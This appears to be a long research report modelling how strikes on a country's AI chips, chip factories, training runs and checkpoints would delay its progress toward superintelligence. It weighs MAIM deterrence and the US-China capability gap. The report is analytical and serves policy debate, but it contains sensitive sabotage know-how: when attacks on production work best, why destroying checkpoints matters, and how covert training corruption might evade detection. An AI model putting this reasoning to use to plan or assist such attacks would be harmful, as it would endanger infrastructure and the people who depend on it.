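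Coding output is a poor guide to how large this help would be. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so a recovery still depends on human staff. Researchers did see signs that AI might soon be able to make such contributions.

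Losing an unfinished model would matter more if each generation of AI did most of the work of designing the next. A separate Forethought analysis examines whether AI could rapidly improve its own software on a fixed supply of chips. It lists training time as one of the main obstacles, since each new generation could take months to train. If an attacker destroys a model in training, the developer has to go through that step again. The previous generation keeps doing research in the meantime, so the second attempt should still start from better methods, but only those the older model has had time to find. Progress then depends mostly on how far the project itself has advanced, so the delay comes closer to the full setback.

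## A model of strikes on national compute

In July 2026 Felix Choussat published a model of large-scale attacks on a country's AI compute. It estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if an enemy destroyed most of its AI chips, the factories that make them, or both. The estimated delay is roughly one to five years, and it is shorter if the country is closer to superintelligence at the time of the attack.

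Choussat now works at the Center for AI Safety, as does Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed MAIM. The model predates Choussat's job there and does not represent the center's views.

### From chips to arrival dates

The model starts with a target, the effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI. Choussat takes two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The model then projects each country's future compute and feeds this into the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more compute speeds up research. Chips and software together determine when each country reaches the target.

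To simulate an attack, the model removes compute from a chosen date onward, recalculates the arrival date, and takes the difference as the effective delay. The loss leaves the country with fewer chips for training and also slows its software progress. Choussat published the code and an interactive version that lets users change how much compute the attack destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether it continues, and whether the victim gives its remaining chips to its leading developer.

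The model takes the growth of world compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and most of the split among countries and clusters from Epoch AI's data. Those data include little about China, so Choussat uses separate estimates of supply and demand that put China's share at about 14% of world compute. He lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

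AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a similar starting point, estimating that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. But it projects that those shares will stay about the same through 2027. This difference in projected shares affects when China would arrive much more than how long an attack would delay it, because the model compares each country's progress with and without an attack. If compute doubles every year, a fall from 14% to 9% of the world total puts China's chip supply about eight months behind where it would be with a constant share, whether or not anyone attacks.

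### Existing chips and new ones

Developers are putting a growing share of their chips into very large clusters, so a few dozen sites could hold most of a country's compute. Choussat first considers an attack that destroys 50% to 90% of today's compute and leaves chip production intact. Even at 90%, the effect on the arrival date is very small, because each year's new chips outnumber the previous year's.

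A simple calculation shows how quickly growth makes up for the loss. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year (a round number, not the model's own forecast), and the country keeps installing new chips on its original schedule. If it has one unit of compute when an attack destroys 90%, then after t years it has

2ᵗ − 0.9

units instead of 2ᵗ. It is back to its old level after 11 months. Three years after the attack it has 7.1 units instead of 8, and it reaches the planned 8 less than two months late. After a loss of 50%, it needs seven months to get back to its old level.

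The table extends this calculation to the other attacks in the model. It shows the country's compute as a share of what it would have had without an attack, assuming that nobody repairs the factories within three years.

| What the attack destroys | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of existing chips | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% of existing chips | 55% | 78% | 89% |
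| 90% of chip production | 55% | 33% | 21% |
| 90% of existing chips and of production | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, then 90% of new chips as they arrive | 6% | 3% | 2% |

By the same arithmetic, a cluster with 5% of the country's compute would take less than four weeks to replace at this rate of growth, if the replacement chips went to the developer that lost the cluster. The January developer's delay of about three and a half months comes mostly from lost work, which this calculation leaves out.

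### Why attacks on production work best early

Very few factories make and package the most advanced AI chips. Choussat estimates that destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the companies that supply their machinery and memory chips were unharmed. The longest delay from this attack is nearly ten times the longest from destroying existing chips. The United States would suffer most from the loss of Taiwan's factories, but China would suffer too, because there would be fewer chips to smuggle.

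Attacking chip production works only if the victim still needs chips that haven't been made yet. In the doubling example, an attack on production three years before the country would have reached its target leaves it with 21% of the compute it expected to have by that date. The same attack three months before leaves it with 86%, because nearly all the chips it needs are already installed. An attack that destroys 90% of existing chips does more damage the closer the country is to its target, leaving it with 89% if the target is three years away and 24% if it is three months away.

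An attacker that waits for clear evidence of dangerous AI has therefore probably waited too long for attacks on the factories to matter much. Choussat makes this point and concludes that an attacker in a hurry would have to attack the data centers directly.

Attacking both existing chips and chip production offsets the weakness of attacking either alone. In the model, the combined attack does not cause a much longer maximum delay than an attack on production alone, but it remains effective closer to the target date. With most of its existing chips destroyed, the country depends on new ones again, so the lost production matters even late in development.

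As a rough check on the length of such a delay, suppose that every year compute doubles and software becomes three times as efficient, so effective compute grows sixfold. Suppose also that an attack on both chips and production leaves the country with a tenth of its planned compute at every later date. If software keeps improving at the same pace, the country needs about 15 months to make up the factor of ten.

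Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years. The essay also argues that most advances in methods spread quickly between the two countries, which is close to assuming that software progress continues at the same pace.

The delay is much longer if software progress depends on the victim's own chips. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45, a country left with a tenth of its compute improves its software at about 35% of the old rate, and its effective compute grows only about threefold a year. It is 2.8 years late in reaching the level planned for one year after the attack, and 4.1 years late in reaching the level planned for three years after. These figures are probably somewhat high, because a country with less advanced software still has easier improvements left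 to find. Still, they suggest that the model's range of one to five years is about what its assumptions should produce.

### Continuing attacks

In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing chips, cuts production, and then destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. The production cut prevents most of the planned chips from being made, and the attacker destroys most of the rest after they are installed. After three years, the country in the doubling example has about 2% of the compute it had planned.

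This is much more effective than a single combined attack, partly because each further cut in compute delays research more than the one before. With the same exponent of 0.45, a year's worth of software research takes 1.4 years with half the compute, 2.8 years with a tenth and nearly eight years with a hundredth. An attacker that has already destroyed 90% of the compute would therefore gain a lot from destroying most of the rest.

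The attacker would also have to fight for years. Choussat conservatively estimates that attacks on chips and production would involve several dozen targets. The delays in the model depend only on the percentage destroyed, not on how many sites must be hit. If developers spread their chips over more sites, losing 90% of them would cause the same delay, but destroying that many would be harder.

### Giving the remaining chips to one developer

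A country that has lost most of its chips can still change who uses the rest. In Choussat's model, the government can hand 90% of the surviving compute, and 90% of all later additions, to the leading developer. The developer stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research, AI researchers and training. If the government does this in the same month as a combined attack, it cancels nearly all of the delay.

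The result is less surprising given how little of a country's compute a leading developer normally uses for research and development. Suppose the developer has 15% of the national total. In the model, customers use 37% of the developer's compute before the attack, so R&D gets the other 63%, or about 9.5% of the national total. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of those that remain. The developer now has 9% of the original national total, all of it for R&D, so its R&D compute has fallen by only about 5%.

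Fifteen percent is a plausible share of national compute for one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If all of that was in the United States, and the country still had about three-quarters of the world total, the three averaged roughly 9% to 13% of national compute each. A developer that started with 10% would have over 40% more R&D compute after the attack than before.

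After a weaker attack, the leading developer can gain even more. If an attack on production leaves the country with 21% of its planned compute after three years, a developer that receives 90% of what remains has about twice the R&D compute it would have had with its original 15% share. In Choussat's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might alarm the American government into giving its leading laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

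The offset would be smaller for a developer that already had a large share. If it held half of the national total before the attack, it would keep less than a third of its R&D compute. If the government had already given it the country's chips for fear of losing the race, there would be almost nothing left to reassign, and the developer would bear nearly the full loss. Choussat argues that the same fears that motivate an attack would lead a government to centralize. If so, the chips could already be centralized by the time of a late attack. The baseline would then already include the offset, so it couldn't reduce the delay.

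The transfer would also be slower than in the model's best case. The government would need legal authority over the chips and some way to make clusters from different owners work together. Companies would lose AI services they rely on, and the developer would lose customer revenue. Small clusters could still run experiments and AI systems that do research, but the sites that can host a very large training run are the most likely targets of the attack.

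Foreign chips could also help. If the United States lost 90% of its 75% share, it would have only 7.5% of the original world total, less than the 10% that foreign countries besides China had in 2024. If allies lent half of those chips, the surviving American supply would grow by two-thirds.

### The size of the delay

Extensive attacks on compute cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years. That limit assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Shortly before superintelligence, software is improving fast enough to make up for many missing chips.

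Choussat gave another result in a comment on the July analysis of tenfold cuts in compute. The modelled attack cuts the leading developer's present and future compute by 90% and also damages chip production. An early attack delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China, which is well above the usual range. The delay falls towards six months as the attack approaches the date when training would have finished.

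A delay of about six months is reasonable when very little work is left. On a tenth of the chips, the last 20 days of a training run take 200 days, which adds 180 days. But this assumes the developer still has its partly trained model, because the strike model covers only the destruction of compute. If the attack also destroyed the weights and every usable checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat the whole run, which for the January run would take almost three years if software stopped improving. The model's estimates for late attacks could therefore be far too short for a developer without good backups.

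### Will the country keep building?

Assuming that the victim keeps to its construction schedule makes the delays much shorter. Choussat acknowledges that an attack would probably frighten off investors and insurers, and says the results apply to a government that pays whatever it takes to keep building on time.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's economic output. If half of that investment disappeared after an attack, the government would have to spend more than $300 billion a year to stay on schedule, and more in later years if spending kept rising. A state that believed its survival depended on AI might well pay. It would also need electrical equipment, construction crews and chips, possibly during a war.

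In the doubling example, if an attack destroys 90% of existing chips and the country then installs new ones at half the planned rate, it needs 18 months to regain its old level of compute, rather than the 11 it would need at the full planned rate. After three years it has 45% of the compute it had planned, compared with 89% at the full rate. The finding that destroying existing chips has a small effect therefore applies mostly to countries that keep spending on new ones.

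*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the same assumption about a voluntary pause. In its model, the supply of installed chips keeps growing whatever a laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later capability than it would have had without pausing. The assumption is more plausible for a pause than for an attack, because the data centers are intact and their owners can expect to use them again. After an attack, investors would have to replace sites that an enemy had just shown it could destroy.

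### How research responds to the loss

The model also depends on how strongly software progress responds to compute, which the AI Futures Project had to estimate partly from its poll of researchers. In the rough calculation for a combined attack, the delay in reaching the level planned for one year later ranged from 15 months, if software progress did not respond to compute, to 2.8 years, if it responded with an exponent of 0.45. That spread covers a large part of the model's range, so better evidence on this relationship would greatly improve the estimate.

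Choussat also assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for the largest past improvements. A rival that loses most of its chips may have to train smaller models, for which some of the best modern methods save a smaller proportion of compute. An attack would then reduce software efficiency as well as the supply of chips, and the delay would be longer than Choussat's estimate.

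The way the strike model combines chips and software may introduce a larger error. Choussat's software calculation is based on the AI Futures Model, which multiplies all past training compute by current software efficiency. If the strike model does the same, it understates the delay.

Suppose a developer needed six months and all of its chips to train its best model, and the target requires ten times as much effective compute. An attack then destroys 90% of the chips. Once software has become ten times as efficient, the multiplication puts the developer at its target even if it has trained nothing since the attack. But this leaves out the time needed for training. The developer would still have to carry out a run as large as its last one, which would take five years on a tenth of the chips. New chips, further software progress or more training of the old model could shorten that considerably.

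The July analysis of tenfold cuts avoids this problem. Its sixfold slowdown would stretch the last year before superintelligence to six years, a delay of five. The strike model caps the delay from an attack in that last year at three years, even when the attacker keeps destroying new chips and holds compute near or below a tenth of its old level. The two models also differ in other ways, so the accounting may not explain the whole gap. Still, three years looks more like a low estimate than a firm maximum for a country that cannot replace its chips or take them from other users.

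## Repeated attacks and late discovery

A rival that can't destroy most of a country's chips would have to attack every time training restarts to hold a developer back for years. Each restarted run is shorter than the one before, so the attacks would have to come more and more often to keep any run from finishing.

### Attacks at regular intervals

Suppose an attack comes every k months and erases all progress, including every checkpoint, and the developer restarts immediately each time. Chips and methods keep improving, so a run that begins t years after the first one lasts L₀ · exp(−gt). The developer can finish once a run fits between two attacks:

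L₀ · exp(−gt) < k

Solving for t gives

t > (1/g) · ln(L₀/k)

This derivation is original to this report. It extends the single-attack formula and also assumes that progress is smooth.

If g is 1.40 and the six-month run is attacked every three months, the first restart would need 4.2 months, so the second attack destroys it too. The run that starts at month six takes 3.0 months and finishes less than a day before the third attack, making the developer three months late. If progress were slightly slower, the third attack would also succeed and the delay would be about five months. With unchanged chips and software progress of 3× a year, the delay would be 5.6 months.

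Monthly attacks work for longer. They can delay the developer until a new run would take less than a month, which happens about 15.4 months after the original start. The attacker therefore needs 16 successful attacks, and the developer finishes 10.9 months late.

| Time between attacks | Successful attacks | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3.0 months |
| 2 months | 5 | 5.9 months |
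| 1 month | 16 | 10.9 months |
| Half a month | 43 | 16.0 months |
| 1 week | 122 | 22.4 months |

Once attacks are frequent, halving the time between them adds only about five or six months to the delay but more than doubles the number of attacks. To hold the developer back indefinitely, the attacker would have to keep shortening the interval as fast as the runs get shorter. If progress continued at the same rate, the attacks would have to come every 2.7 days after three years and every four hours after five years.

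The attacks also have to keep succeeding. From month ten, a run takes less than two months, so a single failed attack lets the developer finish. To cause the full 10.9-month delay, the attacker then needs six more successes in a row. If each attack has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is about one in four.

Surviving checkpoints reduce the delay much more. If each monthly attack destroys only the last week of work, and the developer resumes immediately with its original chips and methods, it finishes seven weeks late after seven attacks. That is a delay of 1.6 months instead of 10.9.

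A developer that expected to lose every checkpoint each month wouldn't start 16 runs it knew would fail. It could use the chips for research until a run could finish within a month, or train a smaller model. The delay to the original target might then be shorter than the table suggests, and the developer would have research results or a smaller model in the meantime.

### When repetition works better

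These results assume that progress continues between attacks. If the attacks also stop research and nothing useful arrives from outside, g is zero, the runs never get shorter, and monthly attacks can hold back a six-month run forever. A partial slowdown also makes the delay much longer. If progress runs at half its usual rate, monthly attacks delay the developer by 26 months, though the attacker now needs 31 of them.

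Destroying replacement chips has a similar effect. Suppose the attacker keeps the developer at a tenth of its original chips, so that the six-month run would at first take five years. Even if software still improves by 3× a year, monthly attacks on training cause a delay of about 40 months, compared with 15 months if the developer had kept all its original chips. If the lost chips also slow research, with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for compute, the delay is about ten years. This resembles the continuing destruction of new compute in the strike model and would require a similarly long campaign.

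The threat of sabotage might also help an attacker, even if no attack follows. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer facing such threats would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Suppose that isolating its clusters and restricting what staff can see slows a developer's progress by 20% for two years. It would lose nearly five months of progress, more than the three-month delay from the two destroyed runs in the table. The 20% figure is an illustration, and better security would also make later attacks less likely to succeed.

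### Corruption that nobody notices

An attacker can also damage a run without stopping it. If the developer keeps training the corrupted model, that time counts as lost work, so r in the delay formula includes the months before anyone notices the damage.

Suppose corruption begins one month into the six-month run and the developer finds it only at the end. It has a clean checkpoint from month one and can restart immediately. On the original chips, resuming from that checkpoint would take five more months, while starting over with the latest methods would take 3.5 months. With newer chips as well, the new run takes 3.0 months, so the developer finishes three months late.

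If the developer had noticed at month one, it could have resumed from a checkpoint with almost no delay, or restarted without one and been only 0.3 months late. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from the five months it took to find the problem. Another month spent working out what had happened and which files to trust would add 20 days of delay, the same as an extra month of repairs.

MIRI is not very worried about this kind of attack. In its essay on MAIM, it argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during pretraining that they would probably notice interference long before the end. Noticing early matters more than being able to go back to the last good version, because that version may be so old that the developer is better off ignoring it, as in the example.

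Research on accidental hardware faults gives some idea of how quickly a developer would notice sabotage. One such fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that this fault disrupted Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and that Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. Large developers therefore already look for corrupted calculations, although they may at first mistake deliberate damage for a bad chip.

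Altenbernd and colleagues also introduced faults into the training of small models on a single GPU. Many had no clear effect on the model's measured performance, even though its weights ended up different from those of an undamaged run. The harmful faults tended to be easy to notice because they caused sudden jumps in the training measurements or invalid numbers that can halt a run. Repeating the most recent training step usually limited the damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise found that on machines with faulty hardware, the weights drifted towards a different solution while pretraining loss stayed similar.

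A corrupted training run may reach a different solution that is no worse. If the corruption leaves every measurement looking normal, the model may still be good enough to use, and the attack then causes hardly any delay. To delay the developer, the attacker must cause damage that goes unnoticed during training but later leads the developer to discard the model. Accidental faults are little help in estimating how often a deliberate attack could meet both conditions.

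Automatic checks still miss many faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detection system on two small language models and caught 71% of the introduced faults in one and 63% in the other, but only 41% to 43% of the smallest faults. The system raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps. If a small fault recurred and each occurrence had an independent 41% chance of detection, ten occurrences in a row would go undetected only about 0.5% of the time, so a fault that lasted five months would almost certainly be detected. But the chances may not be independent, particularly if someone designed the fault to avoid the checks.

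At least one piece of software has been built to corrupt calculations quietly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne identified fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with high-precision calculation software. It was meant to spread through a facility and produce equivalent errors on every machine, which would presumably have made them hard to find by comparing machines. Researchers took about two decades to document fast16 publicly, though its targets may have noticed it much earlier. The targets also had no equivalent of a training loss to watch.

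A false claim of sabotage could also cause a delay. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could make the United States reluctant to trust American models for sensitive work by inserting hidden behavior into them, or merely by saying that it had. If a developer believed such a claim and discarded a sound model on the day it was finished, it would lose the same three months as in the corruption example. More likely, it would keep using the model for ordinary work while it investigated, so the delay would mainly affect military uses.

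### Can repeated sabotage stop a project?

Most published arguments hold that sabotage would slow AI development without stopping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the argument closest to the derivation above. They argue that algorithms and chips can improve without large clusters in particular places, so attacks on those clusters would not stop that improvement. A developer could eventually pass today's frontier without a big data center, especially if it learned to spread training across many sites. They conclude that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently.

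The argument is strong against a permanent halt but does little to show how long "a while" might be. If losing large clusters also slowed research to a small fraction of its normal rate, even a temporary delay could last many years.

An attacker might not be able to keep finding ways in. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, list "Is repeated sabotage viable?" as an open question. They suggest that the number of usable methods might fall to zero as each side uses up the ones it has and strengthens its defenses. Chances to attack would then become rarer just as the attacker needed them more often. For example, if the gap between successful attacks starts at one month and doubles each time, the attacks come at months one, three and seven. The developer finishes before the fourth attack and is 3.7 months late.

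Barnett and Scher also point out that a large pretraining run may be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very hard for a rival to notice or prevent. A developer under repeated attack would have good reason to rely more on further training of existing models.

An attacker seems more likely to run out of workable cyberattacks than of missiles. The Middle East Institute, writing about a series of explosions in Iran, notes that an attacker can hit a target with missiles twice, but repeating a cyberattack on a highly secure site is very difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI systems to make this harder still by finding and fixing security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

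Whether developers become harder to attack is partly a political choice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that it can keep progressing through disruption. A commenter replying to Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues instead that states can already cripple any large AI project and should preserve this vulnerability, for example by agreeing to keep their chips concentrated. Such an agreement would keep repeated sabotage possible for longer, but only while the states kept to it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher who has written on MAIM with RAND colleagues doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible even now without nuclear weapons.

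There is little direct evidence. MIRI's essay reports that players in two tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and that both sides kept advancing at a reduced speed. The author had never seen sabotage halt development in these games, even when players used unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes, but calls this a limited sample. Exercises also reflect what their designers and players already believe about sabotage.

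Iran's nuclear program is the usual real-world example of repeated sabotage. The United States Institute of Peace counts at least a dozen attacks since 2010 that observers have widely linked to Israel, in one wave from 2010 to 2012 and another that began in 2018. After an explosion in 2020 wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz, experts quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) estimated that replacing it would take at least a year. The Middle East Institute described Iran's government as startled but undeterred.

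Iran's nuclear program shows that a determined attacker can evidently return to the same target for years and cause substantial delays. But the dozen attacks, spread over two waves, came at a rate well below one a month and did not end the program. Iran's physical task also didn't become several times easier each year, as AI training does, so the same number of attacks should delay an AI developer by less. An attacker could expect comparable delays only if it found a bottleneck as hard to replace as the Natanz building, such as a chip factory.

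Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, say the policy can be useful even if sabotage doesn't stop a rival's project, because escalating interference would slow the rival down and reveal its intentions. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that these dynamics delay AI development by at least six months. To get this figure, Delaney multiplies a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively enough to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The estimate is a personal judgment and covers politics as well as technology. On the technical side alone, delaying the example run by six months would require successful attacks roughly every two months, with no usable checkpoint surviving any of them.

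## What a delay does to the gap between rivals

A state that sabotages another's AI project may care more about who finishes first, and by how much, than about when its rival finishes. Suppose the January developer leads the world and the attacker trails it by seven months. Without an attack, the leader finishes on 1 July and the attacker reaches the same capability on 1 February of the next year. The attack on 1 May sets the leader back six months, but the leader restarts with newer chips and better methods and finishes around 1 October, three months late. The attacker is still four months behind, rather than the one month it would be if the leader had finished six months late.

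An attack can also slow the attacker, so the general rule is

new gap = old gap − leader's delay + attacker's delay

To catch up, the attacker has to delay the leader by seven months more than it delays itself. Destroying one run falls far short of that, and even an attack every two months that erased every checkpoint would delay the leader by only 5.9 months.

The attacker may also narrow the gap on only one model. If the leader is training its next model on an undamaged cluster and finishes it on schedule, the attacker will still be seven months behind on that one.

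### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of Epoch's capabilities index in that period was American. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model, lagged the leading American models by about eight months.

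Other recent comparisons suggest a smaller gap. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a set of front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this as a shock to policymakers who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla report that gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models.

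In the newest comparison, from December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, so the gap to the best American model is probably longer than 93 days.

Four months is a reasonable estimate of the current gap between released American and Chinese models, but it could easily be wrong by a month or two. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely exactly matches the score of an American one. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, comparing it with the nearest American model above or below will understate or overstate the gap, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries'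 scores and measure the time between them.

The gap also varies by subject. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A government worried about military uses might therefore see a larger gap than the average. Counting the models that American companies keep for internal use would widen it further.

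The table applies the January attack to these gaps, assuming that it costs the attacker nothing.

| Gap before the attack | If the leader were six months late | If the leader is three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Attacker 2 months ahead | Attacker 1 month behind |
| 7 months | Attacker 1 month behind | Attacker 4 months behind |
| 8 months | Attacker 2 months behind | Attacker 5 months behind |
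| 14 months | Attacker 8 months behind | Attacker 11 months behind |

With a four-month gap, an attacker that confuses the setback with the delay would expect to arrive first and would actually arrive second.

### When the leader attacks

Now suppose the leader destroys the same run at a follower seven months behind. A follower that plans its training well loses a little under two months, because the compute needed to match existing models falls so quickly. The gap grows from seven months to just under nine. The same attack by the follower on the leader would have narrowed the gap by three months.

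A follower may also have a large store of outputs from the leader's models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It adds that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as it takes to pass on much of R1's ability to another model. An attack on the follower's cluster would not delete copies stored elsewhere, and the follower could collect more outputs while it waited for repairs.

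The leader could make its attack more effective by keeping its best models to itself. If the follower's methods then improved by only 3× a year, losing the run would delay it by 3.5 months on unchanged chips, and the gap would grow to 10.5 months. But withholding models would slow the follower even without an attack, and with much less risk of war. The leader would lose revenue, though, and the follower could still learn from models already on the market.

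### What the attack costs the attacker

A follower that sabotages the leader also delays the models it learns from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer asked what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies deliberately slowed down. They separate the Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, staff and data from those that come from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage. If much of China's capability comes from the United States, slowing the American companies also slows the Chinese ones.

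The same applies to sabotage. Suppose half the attacker's progress depends on the leader's new models and publications, and sabotage delays these by three months. The attacker could lose up to 1.5 months, in which case the gap would narrow from seven months to 5.5 instead of four. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because an attacker that far behind still has many better models to learn from.

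Retaliation could set the attacker back further. If the leader responds by destroying a similar run, the attacker loses just under two months and ends up about six months behind. If the leader also cuts off access to its models, the attacker might lose 3.5 months on its existing chips. It would then be 7.5 months behind, which is further than before it attacked.

Attacking the chip supply is even riskier for China, because it also relies on chips made in Taiwan. The strike model's author argues that if the United States responded with a proportional strike, China would end up further behind than when it started.

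Damage that slows both sides equally can still lengthen the time gap between them. Suppose effective compute grows sixfold a year in both countries and the follower is seven months behind. The leader then has about 2.8 times as much effective compute as the follower. If the loss of factories cuts growth to threefold a year in both countries, that ratio stays the same, but the follower now needs more than 11 months to reach the leader's current level.

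### How much capability a month is worth

A gap in months matters only because of the difference in capability it represents. Delaney argues that there is no threshold of superintelligence that would automatically make the United States supreme if it got there a week before China, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good.

A delay of a given length amounts to a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A three-month delay therefore amounts to 3.5 points at the faster rate and 1.5 points at the slower one.

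An attacker can narrow the gap in months and still fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap equals 8.2 points, and the January attack reduces it to four months, or 4.7 points. If the rate of progress then doubles, the four-month gap equals 9.3 points, which is more than the original 8.2.

The pace may already be above 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the gap for open-weight models at four months, which corresponds to 8 points. That would imply about 24 points a year, though this figure is rough because it relies on an average over a few releases.

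The largest acceleration would come from AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a decade of research might be done in a year. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of research at the old pace. They answer critics who see little danger in a gap of only a few months by arguing that the first state to automate research could pull far ahead before the other caught up.

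The attacker doesn't benefit equally from this, because faster progress also shortens the delay. On unchanged chips, the January attack delays the leader by 3.5 months if software improves 3× a year, 2.0 months at 9× and 1.5 months at 16×. In each case, the leader loses about a 1.4× improvement in software efficiency. But a seven-month gap amounts to a 1.9× difference in software efficiency at 3× a year, 3.6× at 9× and 5.0× at 16×. If the gap in months stays the same as progress speeds up, a single attack closes a smaller share of the difference in capability.

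### Can a delay of months deter anyone?

A leader that is seven months ahead and expects sabotage to delay it by three months still expects to finish first. To make it lose, the attacker has to threaten a delay longer than the lead. Destroying a single run could nearly do this when the lead is four months, but a follower that close has less reason to attack. Delaney lists China's confidence that it can follow quickly as one reason it might not attack.

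Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM does not depend on the delay from one attack. They would tie threats to especially risky methods, such as fully autonomous AI research, so that even a determined rival has a reason to choose safer ones. If a rival continued despite early attacks, other states could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a government expecting all of this would not seek sole control of superintelligence.

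Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could make the threat of sabotage believable. They cite a 2018 US policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and argue that an attacker unsure of success might decide the risk isn't worth it. The risk is even harder to justify if success would delay the rival by only a few months. They also think China could stay competitive by stealing the weights of American models, which would give it another reason not to attack.

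Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that a government gains little by giving in to a threat of attack. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting a program would be essentially as bad for the government as losing it to an attack. If so, the government might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails or never comes. The objection is stronger when an attack would delay the program by only months, because the government then loses much less by being attacked than by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that more attacks might follow, but then the deterrent is a long campaign or a wider war.

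Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a threat of attack could encourage a developer to hurry, because a side that reaches superintelligence first could use it to prevent the attack. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years needed to turn many of its advantages into real power. On that view, a lead or delay of a few months doesn't decide much. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, likewise reject slowing progress as the goal.

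This disagreement is partly about how suddenly AI will become powerful. If a few months can give one state lasting dominance, even a short delay is valuable to its rival, but the leader also has far more reason to accept the damage and continue. MIRI thinks the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, but accepts that a cautious government might still hold back if it were nearly certain to lose a very large investment.

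Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks) than to stop a rival from gaining one.

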